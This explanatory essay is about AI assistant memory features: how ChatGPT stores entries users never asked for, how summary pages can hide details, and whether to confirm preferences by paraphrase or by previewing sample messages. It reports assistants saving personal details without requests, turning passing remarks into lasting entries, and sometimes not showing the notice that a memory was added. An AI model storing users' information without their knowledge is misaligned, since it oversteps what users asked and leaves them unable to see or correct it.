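Chat assistants have mostly stored things without asking. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied ChatGPT histories that 80 users had obtained under European data protection law and donated. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries, and only 84 (4%) followed a request to remember something. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same share, 4.64%, among 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

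Both studies detected requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "store", and Zaman and Hoque also allowed for misspellings. A correction like "From now on, no emojis in emails to my boss" contains none of these words, but the user clearly wants it to last. Users therefore probably wanted more than 4% of the entries saved. Both studies cover ChatGPT's older saved memories, not Dreaming V3, which depends even less on explicit requests.

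An entry that the user didn't ask for can still be accurate. Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had said. But a grounded entry can make something temporary sound permanent. Zaman and Hoque describe how questions about passing symptoms became lasting entries, such as one stating that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough".

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested this with five models. In an earlier chat on an unrelated subject, such as organizing a garage, the user mentioned in passing that numbers or forms made them anxious. The models' notes included this in 78% to 100% of cases, compared with at most 5% when the user hadn't mentioned it. The effect on later answers was much smaller. Compared with notes from the same chat without the remark, DeepSeek left out important information 8 percentage points more often, and the other four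 models 3 or 4 points more often. Asking before saving the note would have been most useful for DeepSeek's user.

Users can't object to an entry they don't know about. In a study of 40 people, *Ghost of the past* (2024) found that 30 had been unaware of the notice ChatGPT shows when it adds a memory, and 28 hadn't known that it used memories at all. When Zaman and Hoque tried the feature, the notice didn't always appear.

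### What a memory page shows

The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's summary page groups details about the user into categories such as work and travel, and lets the user correct or dismiss each detail. Users can also tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when.

However, the page only summarizes memories that are themselves produced by summarizing. A reply in the forum thread *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?* cites OpenAI's help page as saying that the summary may omit details that are less relevant or not appropriate to show. If the summary doesn't mention emojis, the user can't tell whether ChatGPT has lost the correction or just left it out of the summary.

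A separate feature called memory sources is more useful for tracing a specific mistake. It shows the information that ChatGPT used to personalize an answer and lets the user edit or delete it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. The user has to suspect a mistake before this helps. For example, someone who wonders why a birthday message sounds flat could find "User dislikes emojis" there and remove it.

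Google began to introduce a similar page for its Gemini assistant in November 2026. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that users can see, edit and delete what Gemini remembers. Google officially offers the page only to adults in the United States with a paid plan, though it also worked on a free account outside the country.

Some users want more control than a summary gives them. In the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one person says they used the old list as a "lightweight configuration layer" and that the new system disrupted this. Another thread, *Memory Summary cannot replace Saved Memories for creative work*, contains requests for fixed entries that the system never merges and for a history of earlier versions. These are individual complaints, but the evidence on memory drift supports both requests.

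Turning memory off may not be final either. OpenAI says that past chats remain and that ChatGPT may form new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. This is another reason to prevent rejected preferences from being saved again.

Even when a record is complete and readable, users may not think to check it. Illingworth's instruction was near the top of a memory file that could be opened at any time, but nothing had seemed wrong enough to make Illingworth look.

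### Confirming a paraphrase or a preview

The simplest way to ask a user to confirm a preference is to paraphrase it, such as "I'll remember that you prefer work emails without emojis. Is that right?" A user who meant only emails to their boss might well agree, because the paraphrase sounds close enough and they have just complained about an emoji. The "yes" is informative only if a user who meant something else would have said no.

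The system could instead show the user how it would apply the rule to two sample messages. It should choose messages for which different readings of the rule give different results.

| What the user meant | Email to a colleague | Text to a friend |
|---|---|---|
| No emojis to the boss | Emoji | Emoji |
| No emojis in any work email | No emoji | Emoji |
| No emojis anywhere | No emoji | No emoji |

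An email to the boss wouldn't help distinguish the three readings, since they all give the same result. The system can show both messages with an emoji and let the user delete any emoji they don't want. Each row of the table then corresponds to a different response. If the user deletes only the emoji to the friend, none of the three readings was right, and the system needs to ask more.

Some of the evidence on coding agents favours previews, although none of these studies compared the two kinds of confirmation directly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports it examined. The prompts showed a command but not its effects on the user's files, and even a short, routine-looking command can run a script that does almost anything. A stored rule is easier to read than a command, but the user still has to work out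 what effect it will have.

Anthropic's figures offer weaker support for the same conclusion. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Users may find it easier to judge a description of the whole task than a single command. But plans are also more likely to need changes, so attention doesn't explain the whole gap.

A preview also resembles the decision the system has to predict more closely than a paraphrase does. This matters if, as Slovic found, people's answers depend on how a question is asked. The user's response also gives the system a contrasting example to store with the rule.

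Previews make each request for confirmation take longer to read. Two samples also can't cover every case, and would still leave the email to the whole team with the boss copied in unresolved. Users may accept a sample because it is good enough, as they do with real drafts. The preview is only reliable if the same model writes the samples with the proposed entry in its context, since a hand-made illustration could look right while the assistant later did something else.

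To confirm some corrections, the assistant only needs to repeat the user's sentence back. For example, "Ask me before you send anything" already describes what the user will see.
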